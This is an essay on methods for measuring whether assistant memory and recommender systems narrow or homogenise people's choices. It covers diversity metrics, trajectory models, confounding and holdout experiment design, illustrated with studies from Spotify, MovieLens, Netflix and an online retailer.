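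Changing the categories during a study can also create an apparent trend. Leinster and Cobbold describe a community of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, in which biologists reclassify the most common species as two equally common ones. The effective number at order 1 rises from 2.5 to 3.7, although the animals are the same. If a language model sorts Ruth's choices into categories and the company updates the model in June, her measured breadth could change even if her choices don't.

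The way a company attaches labels can affect measured breadth as much as the labels themselves. Spotify had 13 podcast categories, and when a podcast belonged to several, Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among them. *World's Best Parents* belonged to four, so a person whose only stream was one episode of it would have four effective categories, the same as someone who played four podcasts on four different subjects. People whom personalization drew into podcasts streamed an average of only about 1.5 podcasts, so for many of them entropy must have depended heavily on how producers had labelled their shows. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer labels.

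### Measures that allow for similarity

Leinster and Cobbold's solution is to give each pair of categories a similarity *Z* between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). At order 2, the effective number becomes

*D = 1 / Σ Σ p_i Z_ij p_j*

The double sum is the average similarity of two choices picked at random from the person's record. If every *Z* between different categories is 0, the result is the ordinary Hill number. If Ruth's four Asian cuisines have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, her effective number in the first month is 1.6 instead of 4, and it rises to 3 when she moves to Thai, Italian and Ethiopian food. Any similarity above 0.11 would also show that her choices broadened.

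Accounting for similarity can also reverse a diversity ranking in real data. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those in the understorey below. When the six species are treated as unrelated, the canopy is more diverse at order 2, with 3.7 effective species against 3.2. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. When species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy's diversity falls to 2.4 and the understorey's to 2.8.

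Someone has to decide how similar the options are, and Leinster and Cobbold accept that this makes diversity depend on which characteristics matter to the person using the measure. If the concern is that Ruth's diet has become less healthy, Thai and Vietnamese food may count as similar. Two Thai restaurants may count as very different if the concern is that she has stopped trying new places. Researchers should set the similarities before they see the results.

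**Embedding distance.** An embedding model turns a description of a film or restaurant into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. In their catalogue test, Matz and colleagues averaged the cosine distance, a measure of the angle between two such lists, over all pairs of items a person chose. This method needs no categories, but it compares only the descriptions, which may leave out what the person cares about. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) presents a family of measures that combine similarities of this kind with Hill numbers.

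Measures based on similarity and measures based on categories can give different results. In their Facebook test, Matz and colleagues also estimated the average personality of each page's followers and measured how much it varied across the pages chosen for a user. This variation was almost unrelated to choice entropy (correlation −0.06). The agent that knew nothing about the user reduced the breadth of topics but increased the variation in personality (d = 0.12), while the personalized agent reduced both. Anyone claiming that an assistant narrows choices therefore has to specify which kind of breadth they mean.

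**Genre variance.** If categories lie along a scale, such as from mild to spicy, the variance of a person's choices on that scale can measure their breadth. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) used this measure in a simulation where each item's genre was a single number. Variance measures how far apart choices are, so it can be higher for someone who chooses fewer kinds of item. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone who alternates between the mildest and the spiciest dish has a variance of 25, while someone who eats equally at all eleven levels has a variance of 10.

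**Lineage diversity.** Messages to a chatbot don't come with a genre or a list of categories. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. Their measure is

*D = (log |T| − log E[ |T| / |T_uv| ]) / log |T|*

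Here |*T*| is the size of the whole tree, *u* and *v* are two concepts drawn at random from the messages, |*T_uv*| is the size of the smallest branch that contains both, and E is the average over such draws.

A tree of 1,000 dishes might have an Asian branch of 100, which contains a Thai branch of 10. If no two of Ruth's meals share a branch, the ratio inside the average is 1 and *D* is 1. If every pair shares the Asian branch but no smaller one, the ratio is 10 and *D* is 0.67. If every pair shares the Thai branch, the ratio is 100 and *D* is 0.33. Entropy calculated over individual dishes would give the same score in all three cases.

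The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so close pairs count heavily. If half the pairs share only the whole tree and half share the Thai branch, *D* is 0.43, much nearer to 0.33 than to 1. This can distort the score of a person who has made few choices. If both draws can land on the same meal, ten meals with nothing in common would score only 0.33, so for individuals the two draws should always be different choices.

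The result can also depend on which concepts are included. In the messages that people sent to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qiu and colleagues found that lineage diversity fell over time when they included all concepts, but rose when they included only those related to morality, politics or religion.

### Measuring convergence

The measures so far can describe one person's choices, but when applied to everyone's pooled choices, they mix each person's breadth with the differences between people. Jost shows how to separate the two. The exponential of the average entropy of each person's choices gives the breadth of a typical person, and the exponential of the entropy of the pooled choices gives the breadth of the group. Dividing the group's breadth by the typical person's breadth gives the effective number of distinct people, which is 1 if everyone chooses in the same proportions and equals the number of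 people if no two people share a choice.

The four diners from earlier, with restaurants of kinds A, B, C and D, show how this works:

| | Breadth of a typical diner | Effective number of distinct diners | Breadth of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each diner eats at a different kind | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All four divide their meals between A and B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All four divide their meals among A, B, C and D | 4 | 1 | 4 |

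A move from the first row to the second is convergence without narrowing, and a move from the third row to the first is narrowing alone. The researcher must average people's entropies before converting the result to an effective number, because averaging people's effective numbers directly can make the typical person's choices look broader than the whole group's.

Anwar and colleagues use variances to make the same distinction. They define intra-user diversity as the average variance of each person's choices, and inter-user diversity as the variance of people's average choices. In their simulation, 1,000 users each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds. Recommenders based on past consumption reduced the differences between users but, on average, hardly changed the variety within each user's choices.

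That average hid opposite changes. Choices narrowed among users with mainstream tastes and broadened among users with unusual tastes, because the recommenders pushed both groups towards the most popular items, which mainstream users already favoured. A study of memory should therefore report the average change as well as separate results for people who started with mainstream and unusual tastes.

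Anwar and colleagues also combine their two quantities into single scores, and these are harder to use. Their "filter bubble effect" is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, so it can rise because people grow apart or because each person narrows. Their homogeneity score is

*1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)*

Suppose both diversities start at 4, and then each person's choices narrow until intra-user diversity is 1. Homogeneity rises from 0.18 to 0.24 even though people's averages stay as far apart as before. Reporting the two diversities separately is safer.

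Holtz and colleagues measured how far each person's listening was from the group's average. They listed the share of each person's listening in each of the 13 categories, took 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that list and the average list, squared it, and averaged the result over all listeners. A lower figure means that people's listening is more alike. Small samples distort this measure as well. If four categories are equally popular and everyone likes all four equally, the true figure is 0, but the measured figure is 0.25 if each person makes only one choice. When people make fewer choices, those choices can therefore seem to become both narrower and less alike across the group.

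Inverse popularity is a simpler measure. Matz and colleagues looked up how many people in their data followed each page, took the median for the pages chosen for a user, and reversed the scale so that a higher score meant more unusual choices. Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69. This measure shows whether an assistant steers people towards popular choices, but not whether it gives everyone the same advice. If an assistant recommended Edith Piaf to all its users, their choices would score as highly unusual until the follower counts reflected her new popularity.

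### What to count as a choice

All these measures need a list of choices, and Ruth's life with an assistant produces several.

The options the assistant shows Ruth are the easiest to collect. Researchers can generate them without users, as Tan and colleagues did when they asked models the same questions with and without memory. Researchers can compare the breadth of these options to see whether memory changes what the assistant suggests, but Ruth may ignore the suggestions.

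It helps to compare the breadth of the options a person accepts with the breadth of the options she saw. If the assistant offers five cuisines and she always picks Thai, she is narrowing her own choices. Researchers also have to decide what counts as acceptance, since clicking on a restaurant, booking a table and eating there are different events. In the catalogue test, people added films to a watchlist but may never have watched some of them.

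Ruth's prompts indicate what she is looking for before the assistant has answered. Qiu and colleagues used people's messages in this way, after removing 97,809 conversations whose openings matched those of many others, mostly because someone was using the site to run a piece of software. Prompts are harder to interpret when an assistant has stored Ruth's tastes. She no longer needs to type them, so "somewhere for dinner, please" may replace a message that once mentioned three cuisines and a neighbourhood. The range of concepts in her prompts would shrink even if her interests did not.

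Records of purchases, bookings and viewing come closest to showing what a person consumes. They are the best record of the overall breadth of her choices because they can include those made with and without the assistant. But they don't show who made each decision or when. A restaurant bill may reflect a friend's taste, and a weekly delivery may reflect a single decision she made two years ago.

The choices Ruth makes without the assistant are the most relevant to whether her own habits have changed. Spotify's logs recorded which part of the app each stream came from, so Holtz and colleagues could separate listening that started on the recommendations screen from listening that started elsewhere. Comparing Ruth's own choices with her earlier ones can still mislead. If she lets the assistant handle ordinary weeknights and chooses for herself on birthdays, the meals she chooses will look more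 adventurous than before simply because they are for special occasions.

The lists can produce very different results for the same person. Suppose Ruth takes the assistant's suggestion for ten of 20 meals and eats Thai each time. Tired of Thai food, she chooses the other ten herself and visits five other kinds of restaurant twice each. The effective number of categories is 1 in the assistant's log, 5 in the meals she chose herself, and 4.5 over all 20 meals, only slightly below the 4.7 she started with.

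## Tracking breadth over time, and the narrowing that happens anyway

Two measurements of the breadth of Ruth's choices, taken a year apart, show that it fell but not how. It may have declined steadily, dropped in the month she moved house, or gone up and down all year and happened to be low at the second measurement. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a trajectory, which is a series of measurements of the same person. Even a steady decline would be weak evidence that her assistant caused it, because people's choices often narrow without an assistant.

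### Building a trajectory

The researcher must first decide how much of Ruth's record to include in each measurement. A cumulative window runs from her first recorded choice to the present. A rolling window covers only recent choices, such as the last 20 meals, and drops old ones as new ones arrive.

Cumulative windows are slow to show change. Ruth's effective number of kinds of restaurant was 4.7 over her first 20 meals and 3.2 over 20 meals a year later. A cumulative window covering only those 40 meals would give 4.1. A cumulative count of kinds can never fall, because it still includes kinds she gave up years ago.

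Cumulative windows can also make steady habits look like a trend. A listener might play his favourite album four times every month, along with four new albums that he plays once each and never again. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when plays are spread less evenly over the albums, is 0.30 for each month. In a cumulative window, the favourite's total keeps growing while every other album stays at one play, so the coefficient climbs to 0.48 by the end of the year and then levels off.

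A rolling window avoids this problem but makes the measurements overlap. If the window moves forward one meal at a time, a single unusual meal affects 20 measurements in a row. Separate blocks are easier to analyse because each meal counts only once.

Blocks can cover equal periods or equal numbers of choices. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used the first 28 days of each month, so that every day of the week appeared equally often. Nguyen (2014) describes a study of the film site MovieLens that used blocks of ten consecutive ratings. Equal numbers are safer for measuring breadth, since small samples look narrower than large ones, but the blocks then last different lengths of time. Ruth needs ten weeks to eat out 20 times, while someone who eats out every day needs less than three, so the researcher also has to keep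 track of the dates.

A trajectory can also follow how often a person tries something for the first time. *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (Matsui, Fujikawa and colleagues, 2025) calculated this for viewers of a live-streaming app and called it the turnover rate. A viewer who watches six sessions by new streamers in a week and nine by familiar ones has a turnover rate of 6/15, or 0.4. For Ruth, it would be the share of her meals at kinds of restaurant she had never tried. This rate might reveal a change early, because an assistant that kept suggesting familiar places could stop her from trying new kinds well before she gave up any old ones.

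But the rate also falls when nothing has changed, because people run out of things they haven't tried. Someone who picks at random from ten kinds of restaurant has a 35% chance of trying a new one at the eleventh meal and a 12% chance at the twenty-first. One remedy is to count a kind as new if the person hasn't chosen it for, say, six months.

People who explore often don't necessarily explore broadly. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) sorted 246,000 Bluesky users by how they explored accounts outside their own network. In one group, exploration made up 66.7% of activity but reached only 31.6 authors per person on average. Another group explored at a low rate but reached 293.9 authors per person on average.

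### A model of change

Once there are trajectories for many people, some with memory and some without, a researcher can fit a growth model:

*H_it = a_i + b_i t + c_d + δ M_i t + e_it*

Here *H_it* is the choice entropy of person *i* after *t* months of the study. The starting level *a_i* varies because some people have broader tastes than others. The personal slope *b_i* is how much that person's entropy would change each month without assistant memory. The calendar effect *c_d* covers whatever affects everyone on date *d*, such as Christmas dinners or a rise in restaurant prices. *M_i* is 1 for people whose assistant has memory and 0 for everyone else, so *δ* is the extra change per month that comes with memory. The last term, *e_it*, is chance variation.

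Suppose entropy falls by 0.02 a month without memory and by 0.03 with it. Then *δ* is −0.01, so memory removes about 1% of a person's effective categories each month. After a year, the effective number of categories is 21% lower without memory and 30% lower with it. The difference in slopes measures the effect of memory, because the rest of the fall would have happened anyway.

The slopes also show whether the effect grows. Memory could narrow people's choices a little in only the first week, which would leave a constant gap between the groups. The feedback loop would widen the gap, at least for a while. The model therefore needs a separate term for an immediate drop, or that drop will bias the estimated slope. Estimating separate slopes for the early and late months also helps, because the narrowing can level off. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the share of Ruth's meals at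 her favourite kind of restaurant stopped rising after five months.

Personal slopes matter because people change in different directions. On Bluesky, the overall exploration rate fell from 24.3% to 21.0% as accounts aged, but it rose for a third of users. A model that gives everyone the same slope treats Ruth's twelve monthly measurements almost as if they came from twelve different people, which makes the estimate of *δ* look more certain than it is.

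### Why breadth falls without any influence

**People learn what they like.** Aridor and colleagues show how this can narrow choices even when nobody recommends anything. In their model, a person who tries one item learns something about similar items. Suppose Ruth has no expectations about any restaurant, tries a Thai one, and gets 0.5 points of enjoyment from it. If the correlation between neighbouring cuisines is one half, she now expects 0.25 points from a Vietnamese restaurant and 0.125 from an Ethiopian one, which is two steps away, so she tries the Vietnamese one next.

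A bad meal can have the same result. If the Thai restaurant disappoints Ruth by 0.5 points, she expects −0.25 from the Vietnamese one and −0.125 from the Ethiopian one. If she cared only about expected enjoyment, she would choose the Ethiopian. But she can predict the Vietnamese meal more accurately, and if she dislikes uncertainty enough, she will still choose it. In simulations where each user made 20 choices from 200 items, successive choices became more alike over time, and the effect was stronger among cautious users. The narrowing disappeared when the researchers set the correlation to zero.

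Such narrowing is not necessarily a loss. Among simulated users who had no recommendations and didn't mind uncertainty, those with more varied choices were less satisfied on average, because disappointment led them to try something different. But the model's users never choose the same item twice, so it explains Ruth's drift towards similar films better than her habit of returning to one Thai restaurant.

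**New users sample widely and then settle.** Matsui and colleagues studied 2.2 million users of Pococha, a Japanese live-streaming app, over two years, and found that the balance between watching new and familiar streamers settled as people kept using the app. This took longer than it did for music listeners on Last.fm, perhaps because Pococha viewers can watch only whoever is live.

Something similar happens with AI assistants. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. They divided each person's active days into quarters and counted the different purposes and subjects of the conversations in each. Both counts fell by roughly 10% to 30% from the first quarter to the last among light, medium and heavy users. The quarters had equal numbers of active days but not necessarily of conversations, so part of the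 fall could come from people talking to the assistant less.

The same analysis gave a different result for WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Light and medium users' requests became more varied, while heavy users' requests did not change significantly. But WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so several people who share an address can look like one person with expanding interests. The Copilot records are more reliable on this point, and they suggest that an ordinary user's requests become less varied within months. Researchers who gave memory to new users without a comparison group could mistake this narrowing for an effect of memory.

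**An unusually broad month is usually followed by a narrower one.** Ruth may have tried two of her nine kinds of restaurant in January only because a friend was visiting. Her February would probably have been narrower whatever her assistant did. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme score tend to score closer to their own average the next time.

Figures from Spotify show how large the effect can be. Anderson and colleagues ranked listeners by the diversity of their music and compared the ranks over a year. The correlation with the first month's ranks was 0.72 one month later and 0.56 after twelve. If the relationship were a straight line, listeners at the 90th percentile would on average be near the 79th a month later and the 72nd after a year. The true fall may be smaller, since the most extreme listeners were especially likely to stay where they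 were. More than half of the drop in correlation came in the first month, which suggests that much of it was measurement noise rather than a change in taste.

This matters whenever breadth influences who enters a study. Researchers might recruit adventurous eaters because they have the most breadth to lose, and then find that it falls. Researchers can correct for this by selecting people on one month's choices and taking the starting level from a later month, or by selecting a comparison group in the same way. If they assign memory at random after selecting people, both groups regress equally and *δ* is unaffected.

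### Account age, joining date and calendar date

A company might try to remove these natural trends by estimating how breadth changes with the age of an account. It would run into an identity:

*account age = calendar date − joining date*

Any two of account age, joining date and calendar date determine the third. If the company follows people who joined in the same month, their accounts age exactly as the calendar advances. If it compares new and old accounts on a single day, the accounts differ in joining date as well as age, and early users of a new product may be unusual people.

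More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose breadth falls by 2% with each month of account age and nothing else matters. The company would see the same records if account age had no effect, everyone's breadth fell by 2% each calendar month, and each month's newcomers were 2% broader than users who had joined a month earlier. The company can detect sudden changes, such as a dip every December, but it can't tell how much of a steady trend comes from account age, calendar month or joining month. It has to assume something about one of them, for instance that newcomers are alike from month to month.

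A trend across all of an assistant's users can be misleading about how individuals change. On Bing Copilot, simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all conversations between April and September 2024, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual users and found that most had changed very little, and that later joiners behaved differently from the start. They conclude that new users drove the trend, which could otherwise be mistaken for people learning to use the assistant for harder tasks. That is the most natural reading, although individuals could also look stable if account age and calendar time had opposite effects that cancelled out.

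If newcomers with broad tastes keep joining, average breadth across all users can rise while every existing user's choices narrow.

Even finding an account's true age can take work. The Copilot data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded everyone who had used the assistant in the first three months of the year and treated the rest as new.

Random assignment avoids the identity without solving it. If both groups contain the same mixture of account ages and joining dates, and researchers measure them on the same days, all three trends affect both groups equally. *δ* is then not mixed up with the calendar effect, though the average personal slope may still be.

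### Long records from MovieLens and Spotify

Before such experiments, researchers had to use records that platforms already held. *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), the MovieLens study, says it is the first to measure the filter bubble at the individual level in terms of content diversity. Aridor and colleagues built their model to explain its finding.

The researchers measured how similar films were from the tags users had given them. They discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films to learn the user's tastes. They also discarded the next three months, when people may have been rating films they had seen before they joined. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared a "Following Group", who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with an "Ignoring Group", who had never taken any.

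The films people rated became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films MovieLens recommended. Surprisingly, people who took recommendations narrowed less than people who ignored them. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommenders can help counteract it.

The study was right to compare how much each group changed. But people decided whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with. The length of a user's history may also have affected the grouping, since someone with fifty blocks of ratings is much less likely to have taken no recommendations than someone with two. The result therefore shows that narrowing can occur among people who take no recommendations, but it is weaker evidence that recommendations slow narrowing down.

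The Spotify study seems to point the other way. Anderson and colleagues placed songs in a mathematical space where songs that appear in the same playlists lie close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered around their average position. They separated "organic" listening, which people start by searching or playing their own collections, from "programmed" listening, such as personalized playlists and radio. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening.

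Anderson and colleagues then compared subscribers whose listening had become more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 with those whose listening had become less diverse. The first group had shifted towards organic listening, mainly their own playlists, and away from programmed listening of every kind. The researchers leave open whether the recommendations caused any of this. A person who becomes curious about jazz may start searching for it and so use the automatic playlists less, in which case the change in taste came first.

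The diversity scores were percentile ranks among users who listened to a similar number of songs. Ranking this way removes the influence of activity, but if every listener narrowed by the same amount, no one's rank would change. The study can therefore show who moved relative to other listeners, but not whether listeners as a whole narrowed. Chance also affected who counted as having changed. Since organic listening is usually more diverse, a listener who happened to choose more of their own music in July 2019 would tend to be placed in the group whose diversity had risen, even if their habits had not changed.

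The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The MovieLens study compared how fast choices narrowed among people who followed recommendations and people who didn't, while the Spotify study compared the listening of people whose choices had already become more diverse with that of people whose choices had become less diverse. Neither study assigned recommendations at random over those long periods, and both could track only people who kept using the service.

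### End states and trajectories in simulations

In a simulation, researchers can set how often each user follows recommendations (the adoption rate), so differences between followers and non-followers can't come from the kind of people they are. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) varied this rate and measured diversity after 24 rounds. Simulated shoppers who followed recommendations more often ended up with more varied purchases. Most of the increase came from medium and heavy buyers, while light buyers hardly changed. With nearly every recommender, purchases across the whole market became less diverse at the same time, a combination known as the diversity paradox.

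Barlacchi and colleagues found that simulated Last.fm users who followed more recommendations ended up listening more broadly than those who followed fewer, though breadth fell over time at every adoption rate, including zero. On Amazon, the differences between adoption rates were small, and with some of the eight recommenders tested, people who followed recommendations about half the time ended up buying a slightly narrower range of products than people who never did.

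In the growth model, adoption changed the starting level but left the slope almost the same, so following recommendations did little to speed up or slow down the narrowing in these simulations. Comparing end states would show only the difference in level.

Some of the shared decline may come from how the researchers measured it. They calculated each user's Gini coefficient over that user's whole consumption history, which suggests a cumulative window. With such a window, the coefficient can rise even when habits don't change, as it did for the listener with one favourite album. His coefficient rose quickly and then levelled off, the same shape that Barlacchi and colleagues report for Last.fm. On Amazon the rise was closer to a straight line. Recalculating the coefficient from each month's choices alone would show how much of the decline remains.

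The coefficient also covers only the items a user has consumed. Someone who plays two artists equally often scores 0, the same as someone who plays fifty artists equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues found that on Last.fm, one recommender made people's listening more even mainly by spreading their plays among artists they already listened to, and they caution against reading that as genuine exploration.

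## Holdout cohorts: withholding memory from a random group

The long records from MovieLens and Spotify could not show whether recommendations narrowed anyone's choices, because people decided for themselves how much to rely on the recommendations. A company can avoid this problem with a holdout cohort, a randomly chosen group of users who go without a feature for a long time while others keep it. To test memory, the company would withhold it from the cohort and compare the two groups on how each person's breadth changed over many months. The closest experiments either tested recommender systems or tested memory without measuring breadth.

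### Assigning people and keeping the groups alike

A company can assign people to groups with a hash, a function that always turns the same username into the same random-looking number, so each person stays in the same group every time they log in. During its 2019 podcast experiment, Spotify hashed each username into one of 10,000 buckets and assigned whole buckets at random. It also set some buckets aside as a long-term holdout and kept their users out of experiments on the app's Home screen.

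Spotify used the same buckets for every experiment, so if an earlier test had promoted comedy to one bucket, all of its users would have brought that history into the next test. Holtz and colleagues therefore based their margins of error on differences between the 180 buckets in the podcast experiment, rather than treating its 852,937 users as independent. A company can avoid the problem by adding the experiment's name to each username before hashing it, which reshuffles users for each experiment.

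Counting the users in each group helps check that the groups are still comparable. In the Spotify experiment, the groups with personalized recommendations had about 1% fewer users than the others, a gap too large to be chance. Holtz and colleagues attributed it to random errors in generating the recommendations. But if the software had failed mostly for people with little listening history, the groups would no longer have been alike.

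Both groups then need the same assistant for months, except for memory. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix holdback with a different design. For 60 days in 2025, one group of subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start while the other received every update, so the comparison measured the combined effect of all the updates. In a memory holdout, both groups should receive every update. Otherwise, a new model released in the third month would reach only one of them.

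Memory can also change how fast an assistant replies. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) tested several kinds of memory in a diary chatbot. Replies took 1.9 seconds on average when the model read a short summary of earlier conversations, and 3.3 seconds when it also read the full conversations. If slower replies led Ruth to ask less often, her choices through the assistant would look narrower only because there were fewer of them.

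Ideally, people would not know which group they were in. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026), 516,201 users of an Asian video platform got videos from one of two recommenders for a month, and both groups saw the same interface. Memory is harder to hide. In a field study in *MEM-STRESS* (2026), which tested a stress-management chatbot with and without memory, one participant without it wished the chatbot "had longitudinal memory". People who notice that memory is missing may type out their tastes in every request or switch to another assistant, and either would make the groups more alike.

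Researchers have to count people in the group the hash assigned them to, even if they later switch memory off. Suppose memory reduces the variety of restaurants each user visits by 0.5 effective kinds over a year, and a fifth of the memory group switches it off on the first day. The two groups will then differ by 0.4 on average. Leaving out the people who switched it off will make the gap too large if they are the adventurous eaters, because the rest of the group had narrower tastes from the start. A researcher who wants the effect on people who kept memory on can divide 0.4 by their share of the group, 80%, to get 0.5. This works if nobody in the holdout has memory and if being assigned memory made no difference to the choices of those who switched it off.

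### Four versions of the assistant

A holdout needs at least two groups, but four would show more about how memory affects choices:

| Group | Does the assistant record memories? | Does it use them? |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | No |
| Memory recorded but unused | Yes | No |
| Memory used | Yes | Yes |
| Memory used with deliberate variety | Yes | Yes, with an instruction to include unfamiliar options |

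Comparing the group with no memory to the group whose memory is recorded but not used would show whether keeping a record changes anything by itself. For example, Ruth might avoid some subjects if she knew the assistant was taking notes, or come to think of herself as a Thai-food person after reading its list of her tastes.

In the main test, the assistant records memories for both groups but uses them for only one, so any difference between the groups must come from that use. The unused memories also show what the assistant would record if memory had never influenced the user. If the memories in use mention fewer cuisines than the unused ones after six months, the assistant has probably been recording choices it influenced, as the suspected feedback loop requires. One drawback is that the company collects personal information about people who get no benefit from it, so it should get their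 consent beforehand.

The last group tests whether remembering necessarily narrows choices, which the catalogue test by Matz and colleagues could not show. If breadth fell with ordinary memory but not with deliberate variety, the company could fix the problem without deleting anyone's memory. A fifth group, whose memory stopped growing on the first day, would show how much of any narrowing came from feedback.

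### The Spotify podcast experiment

Spotify's experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the app. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts called "Podcasts to Try" in the second row of the Home screen. For 405,401 users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic information. The other 447,536 saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

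Personalization increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.90%. The 11.51% fall in average choice entropy among streamers was from about 0.62 to 0.55. (A table in the paper gives this difference a positive sign, but the text reports a fall, and the percentage is correct only if the table's two groups are swapped.)

Listeners also became less alike. The paper's measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Holtz and colleagues see a pattern of "Balkanization", in which each person's listening becomes more uniform but differs more from other people's.

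These two results are not independent, because narrowing alone would make people look less alike on this measure. With four equally popular categories, for example, a person's score rises from 0.09 to 0.25 when they go from two categories to one.

The experiment could not test for a feedback loop either. Spotify chose all the recommendations from data it had collected beforehand and never updated them. The shelf also disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast. The results therefore show the effect of a personalized introduction to podcasts but reveal little about influence that builds up with use.

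### When the feature changes who counts

The size and even the direction of the effect on entropy depend on whom the analysis includes. The table compares the personalized group with the control group:

| Streams counted | Number of people streaming | Average entropy, all users | Average entropy, streamers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +36.33% | +21.16% | −11.51% |
| Started from Home | +59.17% | +29.83% | −17.70% |
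| Started elsewhere in the app | +12.55% | +7.36% | −3.31% |

The rise among all users mostly reflects the extra listeners, since non-listeners score 0. Counting only streamers creates another problem, which statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but personalization changed who streamed, so the streamers in one group may differ from those in the other.

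Some invented entropies show how serious this can be. Out of every 1,000 users, about 48 streamed a podcast in the control group and about 65 in the personalized group. Suppose personalization had no effect on the 48 who would have listened anyway, and their entropy averaged 0.62 in both groups. The other 17 tried an episode or two because of the personalized shelf, and theirs averaged 0.35. The average for all 65 is then 0.55. Entropy among streamers has fallen by 11% even though nobody's listening has narrowed, and entropy among all 1,000 users has risen by 20%. Both changes are almost exactly the same as in the experiment.

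Holtz and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making a separate estimate for "always takers", people who would have listened with or without personalization. They assumed that personalization didn't stop anyone from streaming podcasts, so everyone who streamed in the control group was an always taker. The streamers in the personalized group included both always takers and people who streamed only because the shelf was personalized. The researchers used age, gender and account age to estimate how likely each streamer was to be an always taker, and weighted the averages accordingly.

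The result, a fall of 0.070, is almost the same as the raw difference of 0.071 because the method assumes that streamers of the same age group, gender and account age have the same expected entropy, whether or not they would have listened without personalization. This rules out the situation in the invented example unless those three variables can distinguish the two kinds of listener. They hardly can, since together with group assignment they explain only about 0.4% of the variation in who streamed a podcast. The variety of people's music listening might have distinguished the two kinds better.

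A more cautious method is to calculate the best and worst cases, as the Netflix researchers did when they compared the quality of the titles people played. Of the 65 streamers in the personalized group, 17 are extra, but nobody knows which ones. The researcher calculates the average entropy twice, once without the 17 streamers who have the highest entropy and once without the 17 who have the lowest. The true average for always takers lies between the two results.

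At least 17 of the 65 probably had an entropy of 0, because 68% of podcasts belonged to a single category and streamers played only about 1.5 podcasts each. Removing 17 such people would raise the average to 0.74, above the control group's 0.62. So without the assumption about age, gender and account age, the experiment probably cannot show whether always takers narrowed or broadened.

A memory holdout can avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers can choose participants by what they did before assignment, such as eating out at least once a week. They can also count all of each participant's meals, including those that didn't involve the assistant, so that people don't drop out of the data when they use the assistant less.

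Evaluators should still compare equal numbers of choices per person. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports an experiment with AI search for news. In the main analysis, which covered people who read at least two articles or AI answers, AI search made reading less concentrated, lowering the average Gini coefficient by 0.0129. The reduction was 0.0128 when the researchers counted only two articles or answers per reader, so extra reading does not explain the result. Differences in who reached the two-item minimum still might, because AI search helped more people reach it.

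### Listening outside Home, and after the experiment

The personalized shelf appeared only on Home, so streams from elsewhere, such as the search screen and users' own libraries, could show whether its influence had spread. People in the personalized group started 10.47% more podcast streams outside Home than people in the control group. Among those who started any, entropy was 3.31% lower in the personalized group, with a margin of error of 1.77 points. The researchers take this as evidence that personalized recommendations can affect what people look for on their own.

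There are simpler explanations. Personalization increased the number of people who streamed outside Home by 12.55%, so this comparison is also between differently selected groups of people. Someone who found a podcast on the shelf could also have played the next episode from her library later, which would count as listening outside Home. This may have been common, since the shelf disappeared after the first stream.

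The researchers followed the same users until 17 July, about eleven weeks after the experiment ended. The effects on streaming, entropy and differences between users shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on Home and elsewhere. Holtz and colleagues conclude that a short exposure to personalized recommendations does not change people's listening in the long run.

The conclusion is plausible, but the washout was not clean, because Spotify removed the shelf only briefly before giving everyone the personalized version in late May. The former control group then received the same kind of recommendations, so the groups would probably have grown more alike even if the experiment had a lasting effect. Only about three weeks are free of this problem. A proper test of lasting change would withhold the feature from both groups for a planned period.

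### The opposite result at an online shop

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found nearly the reverse of the Spotify pattern. Their experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 on a large retailer's Canadian website, with 1,138,238 users. On product pages, one group saw products that people who viewed the item had also viewed, another saw products that its buyers had also bought, and the control group saw no recommendations.

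Both kinds of recommendation concentrated total sales. In the version based on purchases, the five most popular product types made up 14.5% of sales, compared with 10.0% in the control group. Customers also bought across more product types. The top five each shared buyers with an average of 52 other types, up from 36. According to the paper's 2017 manuscript, recommendations helped individuals explore, but similar people explored the same things.

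The evidence about individuals is weak because only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item. Individual breadth rose for films, but for most product categories the change was not distinguishable from zero.

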